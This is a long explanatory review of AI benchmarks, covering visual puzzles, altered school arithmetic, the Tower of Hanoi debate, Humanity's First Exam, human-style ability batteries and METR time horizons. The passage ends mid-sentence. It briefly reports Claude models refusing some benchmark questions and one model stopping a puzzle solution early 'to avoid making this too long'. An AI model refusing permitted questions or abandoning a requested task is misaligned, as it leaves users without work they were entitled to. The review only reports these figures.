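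Too little training would explain why models handled five rings better than six and filled grids better than empty ones. The best direct evidence comes from SSoN, a Princeton University test in which the solver must find which of four pictures of indoor scenes shows a different place. According to 杨 (2026), in *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准*, people got 83.3% right and the best model 39.7%, while most models did worse than guessing. Changing the prompt helped only slightly. Exact information about the camera helped more, but accuracy stayed below 50%. Training on the task nearly doubled accuracy, even for rooms that had not appeared in training.

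Modest amounts of training have not brought models up to human performance. Chen and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 1,400 BabyVision-style questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. In *Easy for Children, Hard for AI*, which tests similar early skills, the best 7-billion-parameter model reached 52.01% after additional training, compared with 96% for five-year-olds. The commercial models improved far more on BabyVision in 2026, but their developers have not shown how much of the improvement came from training.

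Chen and colleagues favour the "verbalization bottleneck" explanation, in which models turn a picture into language before reasoning about it and lose whatever language cannot express. Their training experiment offers some support. The model improved on three of the four groups of tasks, by 5.9 to 6.7 points, but its score for following lines fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Reinforcement learning mainly encourages longer and better-organised written reasoning, which probably helps least with following a line.

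Longer reasoning did not help on the 2024 test of simple shapes either. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.59% with extended reasoning and 72.75% without it. On BabyVision, however, the largest Qwen3-VL model did better with extended reasoning, scoring 22.2% compared with 19.5% without it.

Models that draw their answers instead of putting them into words also did badly at tracing lines. Chen and colleagues gave three image generators an adapted set of 280 questions and instructed them to mark the solution on the picture. The best, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three solved a single maze or line-connecting puzzle. Image generators may draw badly for other reasons, but the result suggests that words are not the only obstacle and makes it unlikely that drawing alone is the solution. The classifier experiment also counts against taking the bottleneck to be literally one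 of words, since visual tokens are not words and contained the detail that the models failed to use.

Too little training is the most convincing of the three explanations for the failures on simple shapes. A language model could easily fail at these tasks if it has the right information but has rarely needed to use it. The cause is less clear for long, tangled lines, because nobody has shown that the visual tokens keep enough detail, and the extra training did not help.

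### Remaining weaknesses in late 2026

Models had overtaken people on some spatial questions by November 2026. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether a solver can work out how a scene changes after a movement. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra got 94.2% right and people got 87.2%. On questions that depend on a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, GPT-6 Astra got 85.6% and people got 71.3%. People often gave the answer that had been correct before the movement. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

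GPT-6 Astra could still misjudge where a person was looking. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of someone whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes look to the left. In an early version of the test, GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models each answered in all three attempts that the person was looking towards the viewer. They seem to have judged the gaze by the direction of the head. *HumanSightBench* cautions that a wrong answer does not prove a failure of perception, since a model may have misunderstood what the question refers to.

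The same caution applies to studies that sort errors by type, but several point to perception. Perceptual errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, classified 8,573 failures by 24 models. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to mistakes in inferring something the picture did not show, such as a person's motive, and 5% to faulty logic. The most common single error was missing the detail that decided the answer.

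## Tests that repeat, reword or enlarge familiar problems

Someone who knows how to work out a 10% tip can do it for any bill, and will get the same answer if they repeat the calculation. If they can do it for $40 but not for $60, they have probably memorised an answer rather than learned the method. Researchers test AI models in a similar way, by taking a kind of problem that a model can solve and changing the names and numbers, making the problem longer, or asking it again. In 2024 and 2025 such changes often made models fail, and some researchers concluded that the models were not really reasoning. The best models of late 2026 fail much less often, but testing them only once on each question still misses some of their unreliability.

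### School problems with new numbers and extra clauses

GSM8K is a popular set of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. They gave the resulting 50 versions of the 100-question test to 25 models.

Scores fell more when the numbers in a problem were changed than when the names were. Google's small model Gemma2-9b-it fell from 87% on the original problems to an average of 79.1% on the new versions, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Contamination may explain some of the drops, but Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are not statistically significant under a test that some critics consider more suitable.

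Scores also varied between versions, with a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone would produce a similar spread, although the researchers took it as a sign of fragile reasoning. The model averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. A model with an independent 82.1% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The spread therefore adds little to the average, which shows that the model failed almost a fifth of these simple problems.

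AI models had more trouble with longer problems. In one template, the solver calculates the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after 10 minutes. A harder version adds a rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10. The call then costs $6 + $7.50 + $10.50 = $24, or $18 after the discount. Each step is still easy, but there are more to keep track of.

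The researchers also added clauses that don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

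| Model | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The drops in the last column are much better evidence of pattern matching than the variation between versions. In ordinary school problems nearly every number matters, so a model that has learned to use every number will subtract the small kiwis. Showing some of the models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, hardly helped. But Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the altered problems to people, who may also assume that a teacher mentions the small kiwis for a reason.

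Longer problems were already less of an obstacle for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which did as well with two extra clauses as without them. But Kelly and colleagues found that models from 2026 still sometimes accepted a false premise or answered a more familiar question than the one asked, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle. These mistakes made up 8% of the wrong answers in their test of 18 models, or less than 1% of all answers. Only some questions contained such traps, so models fell for them more often than that figure suggests.

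A model can also get the right answer to a reworded problem without solving it. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a test in which a model must decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The test presents each problem in six wordings. A model that nearly always answers "yes" can score deceptively well, so the test also requires the model to give values that meet every condition, which software can check.

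### The Tower of Hanoi and other growing puzzles

In June 2025 another Apple team tested what happens when a puzzle keeps the same rules but gets bigger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It starts with n discs of different sizes on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

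To free the largest disc in an n-disc Tower of Hanoi, the solver must first move the other n − 1 discs to the middle peg, then move the largest disc and put the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. Ten discs need 1,023 moves, and 15 need 32,767. The method stays the same as discs are added, and each move is easy.

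The models had to list every move. With extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero. Around the same point they began to reason less, even though they were mostly far below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

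Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on a shorter puzzle called River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With three pairs, the solution takes only 11 crossings, but the model usually made a mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. If that is right, the model's familiarity with a puzzle affected its performance more than the length of the solution did.

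### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Within days, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was at fault. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 discs takes some 328,000 tokens, but the models' output limits were 64,000 or 100,000, so no model could have listed it, however well it reasoned. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the paper's writing.

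These limits do not explain the failures with eight discs, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that models failed well below their limits, but argues that they chose to stop. One model's output included the line "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early cannot explain most of the failures, because it would leave a solution unfinished, and these models made illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs.

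Lawsen was right about another fault. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The revised version of the paper leaves out those cases and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. The main result still holds, because models were already failing on smaller puzzles that can be solved.

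The models did much better when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 discs. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials for a precise estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating the program as proof of understanding, but a model that can write it has the general rule in some form, and its trouble is carrying out the rule move by move. Many people who know the rule would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

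*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) proposed dividing the puzzle into stages, so that the model never has to produce a long answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided it as far as possible, asking for one move at a time. Their system solved the 20-disc puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake and needed only fairly small models without extended reasoning.

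For each move, the system collected answers from separate runs of the model until one answer led every other by k votes. It discarded badly formatted answers, which were more likely to be wrong. If the model is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the whole solution has about a 34% chance of being correct. Raising k to 4 increases this to about 99%.

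This is strong evidence that the collapse came from errors compounding over a long answer, not from an inability to follow the rule. But the researchers divided the work into steps themselves, and software passed the position from one step to the next, so the result does not show that a model can organise a long task on its own.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues combined repetition and rewording in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026. They began with AI mistakes shared widely on social media and identified 23 basic skills, such as counting objects and following instructions. They then wrote new questions, called seeds, each meant to test one skill. A seed had to be simple to explain and easy without special knowledge, and it had to look absurd for a leading model to fail it. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

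The team wrote four variants of each seed by changing details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. At least one model also had to get each variant wrong, this time from a panel of seven. That left 315 families of five questions. The team then tested the seeds on people and checked for faults, which reduced the number of families to 136. It dropped one variant from each family, so the final exam has 544 questions, of which 316 include a picture.

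Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is C(c,4) / C(6,4), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are and 0 if fewer are. The exam's two main measures combine these chances across a family:

- The floor, which the paper calls family pass^4, is the product of this chance over the four questions. It estimates how often all 16 answers (four to each question) would be right.
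- The ceiling, family pass@4, estimates how often at least one of the 16 would be right. It is 1 minus the product of C(6 − c,4) / C(6,4) over the four questions.

Suppose a model gets three questions right all six times and the fourth right five times. Its ceiling for that family is 100% and its floor is 33%. The Family Reliability Gap is the average difference between ceiling and floor across all families. The table shows results for eight of the models, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points.

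| Model | Single answer right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 19.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 73.7 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 100.0 | 44.7 | 55.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 98.5 | 25.6 | 73.0 |
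| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 | 80.1 |

Part of the gap for Anthropic's models comes from refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and its floor would rise to 67.4% if those refusals counted as correct.

The models were less reliable with pictures. The nine best models got all 16 answers right in 83% to 97% of text-only families, but in only 64% to 89% of families with pictures. Longer reasoning helped mainly with text. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its floor fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

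### Repeated errors and occasional slips

The five best models averaged 97% on single answers and got all 16 answers right in 85.8% of families. If their errors were independent, that figure would be about 61% (0.97^16). The errors are not independent because the 16 answers cover only four questions, and these models usually get the same result when they answer a question again. Their success rate is therefore only slightly below the 88.5% expected for four independent answers (0.97^4).

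GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example. On an average question, it had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four answers right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right. It made almost no occasional slips, but it failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time. The kind of voting that solved the 20-disc puzzle would not help with those questions, because most of the votes would be wrong. Weaker models slip more often. Across the models, repeated failures and occasional slips each accounted for about half of the shortfall in the floor.

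Kelly and colleagues conclude that a missing ability is rarely the reason leading models fail, since the models almost always get at least one of the 16 answers in a family right. This is weak evidence, because one right answer to any of the family's four questions is enough. The distribution of errors is better evidence, because among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one question that the model ever failed. A model that could not count at all, for example, would also fail the family's other counting questions.

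Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. Of the 108 answers to it, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three questions combined. Something in that variant misled the models, even though the researchers had checked that it followed the same logic and had a clear answer. The models could apply the skill in most cases, but it did not fully generalize.

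### Humanity's Last Exam

The name *Humanity's First Exam* alludes to a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Most questions require graduate-level or highly specialised knowledge, and a quick web search should not be enough to answer them.

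In January 2026, a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 53% despite refusing 9% of the questions. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. Artificial Analysis has since added HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, to its *AI Model Evaluations*.

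Claude Opus 5.5 got 91.2% of single answers right on the easy exam and 61.4% on the hard one. Its floor on the easy exam, 63.0%, is close to its hard-exam score, but the two aren't comparable because the floor doesn't count single answers.

Within the easy exam, however, models tended to be less accurate at the skills where people were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 skills. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where the models were weak. A model's success on questions that are hard for people therefore does not reliably predict which easy questions it will fail.

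### From inconsistency to a lack of understanding

People also fail questions they are capable of answering. They gave 248 wrong answers to the candidate seeds for *Humanity's First Exam*, and the reviewer judged that 244 of these were the person's mistake rather than a fault in the question. One seed was a question about an event that had never happened, and three of the four people answered it by naming a real treaty. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people agreed with the official answers to nine sets of test questions only 69.7% of the time on average, although some of the official answers may have been wrong.

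Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people repeat such errors. They gave everyday reasoning problems to 70 more people and later retested each person on the problems they had got wrong. The second answers were only moderately consistent with the first. Some of the errors were probably slips and others real misunderstandings, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a person lacks the rule, and the same caution should apply to a model.

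*Humanity's First Exam* has no comparable human floor, because the people in the study answered only the seeds, and only once each. The standard is strict, since someone with their 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, and with independent errors, would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably repeat some of their errors, as models do, so their true floor could be much higher.

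The test includes only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so GPT-6.2 Astra's floor of 92.4% does not mean that it is unreliable on 7.6% of everyday tasks. Most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing the questions, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may share weaknesses with the older models. The older models are at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5, which was used in selecting the questions, has a floor of 51.7%, so the rise to 92.4% probably overstates how much reliability has improved.

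The type of error a model makes is better evidence about its understanding than the number of errors. A model may miscount a pile of overlapping keys and still understand counting, but if it subtracts the small kiwis, it has misunderstood the problem and given an answer that would be right for a more familiar one.

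## Test batteries scored against the range of human abilities

Arithmetic problems and counting questions test only a few human abilities. Psychologists usually assess a person with a battery, a set of tests that each measure a different ability, and look at the profile of strengths and weaknesses. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this method to AI. They found that GPT-5 matched a well-educated adult at reading, writing and mathematics but could not form lasting memories at all. Researchers disagree about how to turn such an uneven profile into one score, and about whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines.

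### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The battery is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Some tests are more closely linked than others. Someone with a large vocabulary probably also knows a lot of history, for example, but may not be quick at rotating shapes in the mind. Psychologists use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together, and they take each group as evidence of an underlying ability.

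The theory arranges these abilities in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and processing speed, are in the middle, and general intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory and made each worth 10 points out of 100. They specified tasks for each ability but did not fix a set of questions, so that graders could use the best tests available at the time. Different graders may therefore reach different scores.

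| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 or 5 |
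| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 or 58 |

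GPT-5 has two totals because the paper gives it 5 points for working memory in a summary table and 4 in the detailed breakdown.

The on-the-spot reasoning scores are the most relevant to finding new patterns. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, but only two of the four points for induction. It also did not get the single point for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes.

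Perception may explain much of the shortfall in induction. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of pictures. With the text versions, they did better than most people.

The Hendrycks and colleagues project website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score. The reasoning scores are probably out of date, because by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games from the results of its own actions, which is close to what the adaptation test requires. That success is much weaker evidence about long-term memory storage, the other large gap in GPT-5's profile.

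### The missing long-term memory

Storage is worth ten points: four for linking unrelated things, three for remembering the gist of a story or event, and three for recalling something exactly. The tasks include naming a person introduced to the model the day before, summarising yesterday's draft of a novel, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. GPT-5 scored zero on all three parts. Its parameters don't change after training, so one conversation doesn't alter the model used in the next.

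A large context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) can hide this gap in memory. If a user pastes in all of a project's documents, the model can answer as though it remembered the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a strength masks a weakness. Relying on the context window this way takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails for work that builds on days or weeks of experience.

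Web search can similarly hide a weakness in retrieval. GPT-5 got four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding false statements. According to Khoja and Hiscott, without web access it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts. Anthropic's models made up answers much less often, which suggests that developers already know how to reduce the problem.

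Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close every gap except storage, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory and AGI, makes the stronger claim that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning depend on explicit memory and cannot come from statistical learning alone. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model without any storage could score at most 90%, so the forecast assumes that someone will make the breakthrough. In a later note to their article, Khoja reported being more confident in the forecast because of newer models.

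The zero is good evidence about GPT-5 itself but does not settle how to score a product that saves notes between conversations. Such a product could look up last week's grocery list and pass that task as written, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that looking things up in stored documents is no substitute for an integrated memory. The difference would probably show more in skills than in facts. An office clerk can write down that a client wants invoices in euros. After a thousand invoices, the clerk also works faster and notices odd ones at a glance, and those skills are hard to put in a note.

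### Averages and weak points

Adding up the ten scores lets a system make up for a missing ability with strength elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system without memory or perception is not general, whatever its average. Fourati's alternative uses the generalised mean. For n abilities with scores x₁ to xₙ, it is

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

The number p determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. A system that scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, a geometric mean of 30% and a harmonic mean of 18%.

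GPT-5's scores, as fractions of full marks, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Because one score is zero, their product and geometric mean are also zero, and would be even if GPT-5 got full marks for the other nine abilities.

To avoid this collapse, Fourati replaces any zero with one millionth of full marks. The product is then about 0.000000009, and its tenth root, GPT-5's geometric mean, is 16%. That figure depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of one millionth. With one hundredth, it would be 39%.

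Fourati's final measure is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. Fourati considers even 24% too generous, because the score for a single ability can also hide weaknesses. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, includes the zero for adaptation.

Fourati prefers this measure mainly because abilities depend on each other. People need working memory to reason and lasting memory to learn, and the weakest part of an engineered system often limits the whole. The range of p is a compromise, because the ordinary average exaggerates progress and the harmonic mean reduces nearly all of it to zero.

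Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles. This is weak support. GPT-6.2 Astra got 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but if it still cannot store memories, it would score no more than about 38% on Fourati's measure, even with full marks for the other nine abilities.

The same calculation supports using the ordinary average. A system that scored 40% on every ability would get 40% on Fourati's measure, slightly more than the system with nine perfect abilities. Yet the system with nine perfect abilities would be far more useful for any job that fits into a single session, and its ordinary average of 90% reflects that.

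The ordinary average also depends less than the geometric mean on how researchers divide up mental abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one broad ability, as psychologists used to. If the AGI score did this too, GPT-5 would get 20% for the combined ability and would no longer score zero on any ability. Its ordinary average over nine abilities would be 62%, only slightly higher than before, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 55%.

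Fourati accepts the ordinary average as a useful measure of breadth and recommends reporting it alongside the stricter one. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their total can mislead and recommend publishing the whole profile. The profile is the safest of the three because readers can see the zero for storage and judge how much it matters for their purpose.

### A general factor in model scores

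Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together, rather than a high total score. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same tendency in AI by treating 39 models, dating from February 2019 to December 2025, as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

Krakauer found that scores on every pair of the eight benchmarks with enough data were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82. Krakauer then calculated how much of the variation in scores a single general factor could explain, where 100% would mean that one number per model was enough to predict all its scores. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, the figure was 90%, compared with 40% to 60% typically found for people.

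That figure is high partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, but the factor still explained 77% after Krakauer removed this trend. The earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites found about 66% in a much larger sample of 591 models.

Krakauer also compared models released at around the same time, using four of the benchmarks.

| Release period | Number of models | Variation explained by the general factor |
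|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising in reasoning, programming or tool use after 2023, when they had all relied on bigger networks and more data. This is plausible, but the evidence for a decline is thin. Four models are too few to test the last figure statistically, and Krakauer could not confirm that a second factor had appeared. Saturation could also produce a decline. When most models score above 90% on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely due to chance, which weakens their correlation with scores on other benchmarks.

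After subtracting the general factor, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations between the five benchmarks, averaging −0.24, and took them as a sign that gains in one ability come with losses in another. But the method would produce an average of about −0.25 even without a trade-off. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. The correlations between individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two groups of related skills.

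A strong general factor does not show that models are generally intelligent. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor reflects achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence. Factor analysis also cannot reveal that every model lacks an ability, because it uses only differences between models. If all 39 models scored zero on a test of storing memories, adding that test would not change the general factor.

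### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues proposed another set of ten abilities in March 2026. Eight of their "faculties" are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, as when a student realises that an answer is only a guess. Executive functions include planning and resisting distraction. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

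The list separates learning from memory, which would help show whether a system with a failure like GPT-5's never took in a new fact or took it in and later lost it. The list leaves out speed, which Hendrycks and colleagues score as an ability, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues still want researchers to measure it separately.

In their procedure, researchers first give the system several private tests of each faculty, in varied formats, and have an independent party check the tests. They then give the same tests to a broad sample of adults and calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile with no overall total, so a strength can't cancel out a weakness. They expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks.

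Ranking a system against people has a drawback on easy tests, because a system can be almost always right and still rank near the bottom. This happens, for example, if it scores 95% and nearly everyone scores between 98% and 100%. Whether that matters depends on the job, since a 5% error rate is tolerable in sorting holiday photographs but not in reading road signs.

The framework has not yet produced a measured profile showing how close a real system is to general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and report that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a public contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, to create the missing tests.

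### Human tests and artificial minds

The best argument against using human tests on machines is that a short test measures a broad ability only because certain abilities tend to occur together in people. A child who can fill in the missing letter in "do_r" can usually read simple words, and one who can't will not be writing good essays. GPT-4 got no marks for this kind of letter task but full marks for writing. It receives text as tokens that often cover several letters, so it can use a word well without being given its spelling.

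CHC theory comes from studying differences between people, and nearly all healthy adults can remember what they did yesterday. The theory was never meant to describe a mind that has mastered calculus but cannot remember the previous day. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* uses the AGI scores in equations about people and machines, and explicitly assumes that both can be measured on the same scale.

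A machine may also pass a test in a way that people cannot. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a test of spatial working memory that involves searching boxes for tokens. A person has to remember which boxes to avoid, but a model may be able to reread its earlier guesses in the conversation. GPT-5 scored about 0.99 out of 1 on two versions of the task, perhaps without needing much memory in the human sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.73 and 0.48 on the same versions, so the task was still hard for some models.

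The best argument for scoring AI against human abilities is that the tests need not reveal how a system works. Burnell and colleagues ask only what a system can accomplish, and they deliberately ignore human mechanisms such as the division between short-term and long-term memory. If an assistant cannot say what a client told it yesterday, that is a practical problem whatever the cause. Human tests also provide a standard that nobody chose to make AI look good or bad. Kelly and colleagues, by contrast, built their exam of easy questions entirely from ones that some model had already got wrong.

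This second argument justifies taking individual results at face value, including the zero for storage, but not inferring a broad ability from a handful of tasks. For people, that inference rests on a century of data about which abilities correlate, and researchers would need similar data from models. Krakauer's study is a start, but its five main benchmarks contain no tests of vision, hearing or lasting memory.

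Researchers can also check whether a low score on a faculty predicts failure in practice. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks, and that one with weak social understanding will struggle in complex interactions with people. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established these links.

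## Tests of long, independent work

The best-known test of whether AI can handle long tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit, which measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. In March 2025 the best model completed about half of the software tasks that took people 50 minutes, and by November 2026 leading models could finish tasks that took people about a working week. AI systems have done much worse on less tidy work. In October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

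### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. Models usually finish several times faster. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, took people a few seconds. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

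The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and the researchers average the times of those who succeed.
2. The model attempts each task several times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

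The curve has the formula

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. The number β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Using logarithms means that going from one hour to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from four hours to eight. Each doubling of length therefore divides the odds of success by the same amount.

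Suppose a model succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, and each doubling of length halves its odds.

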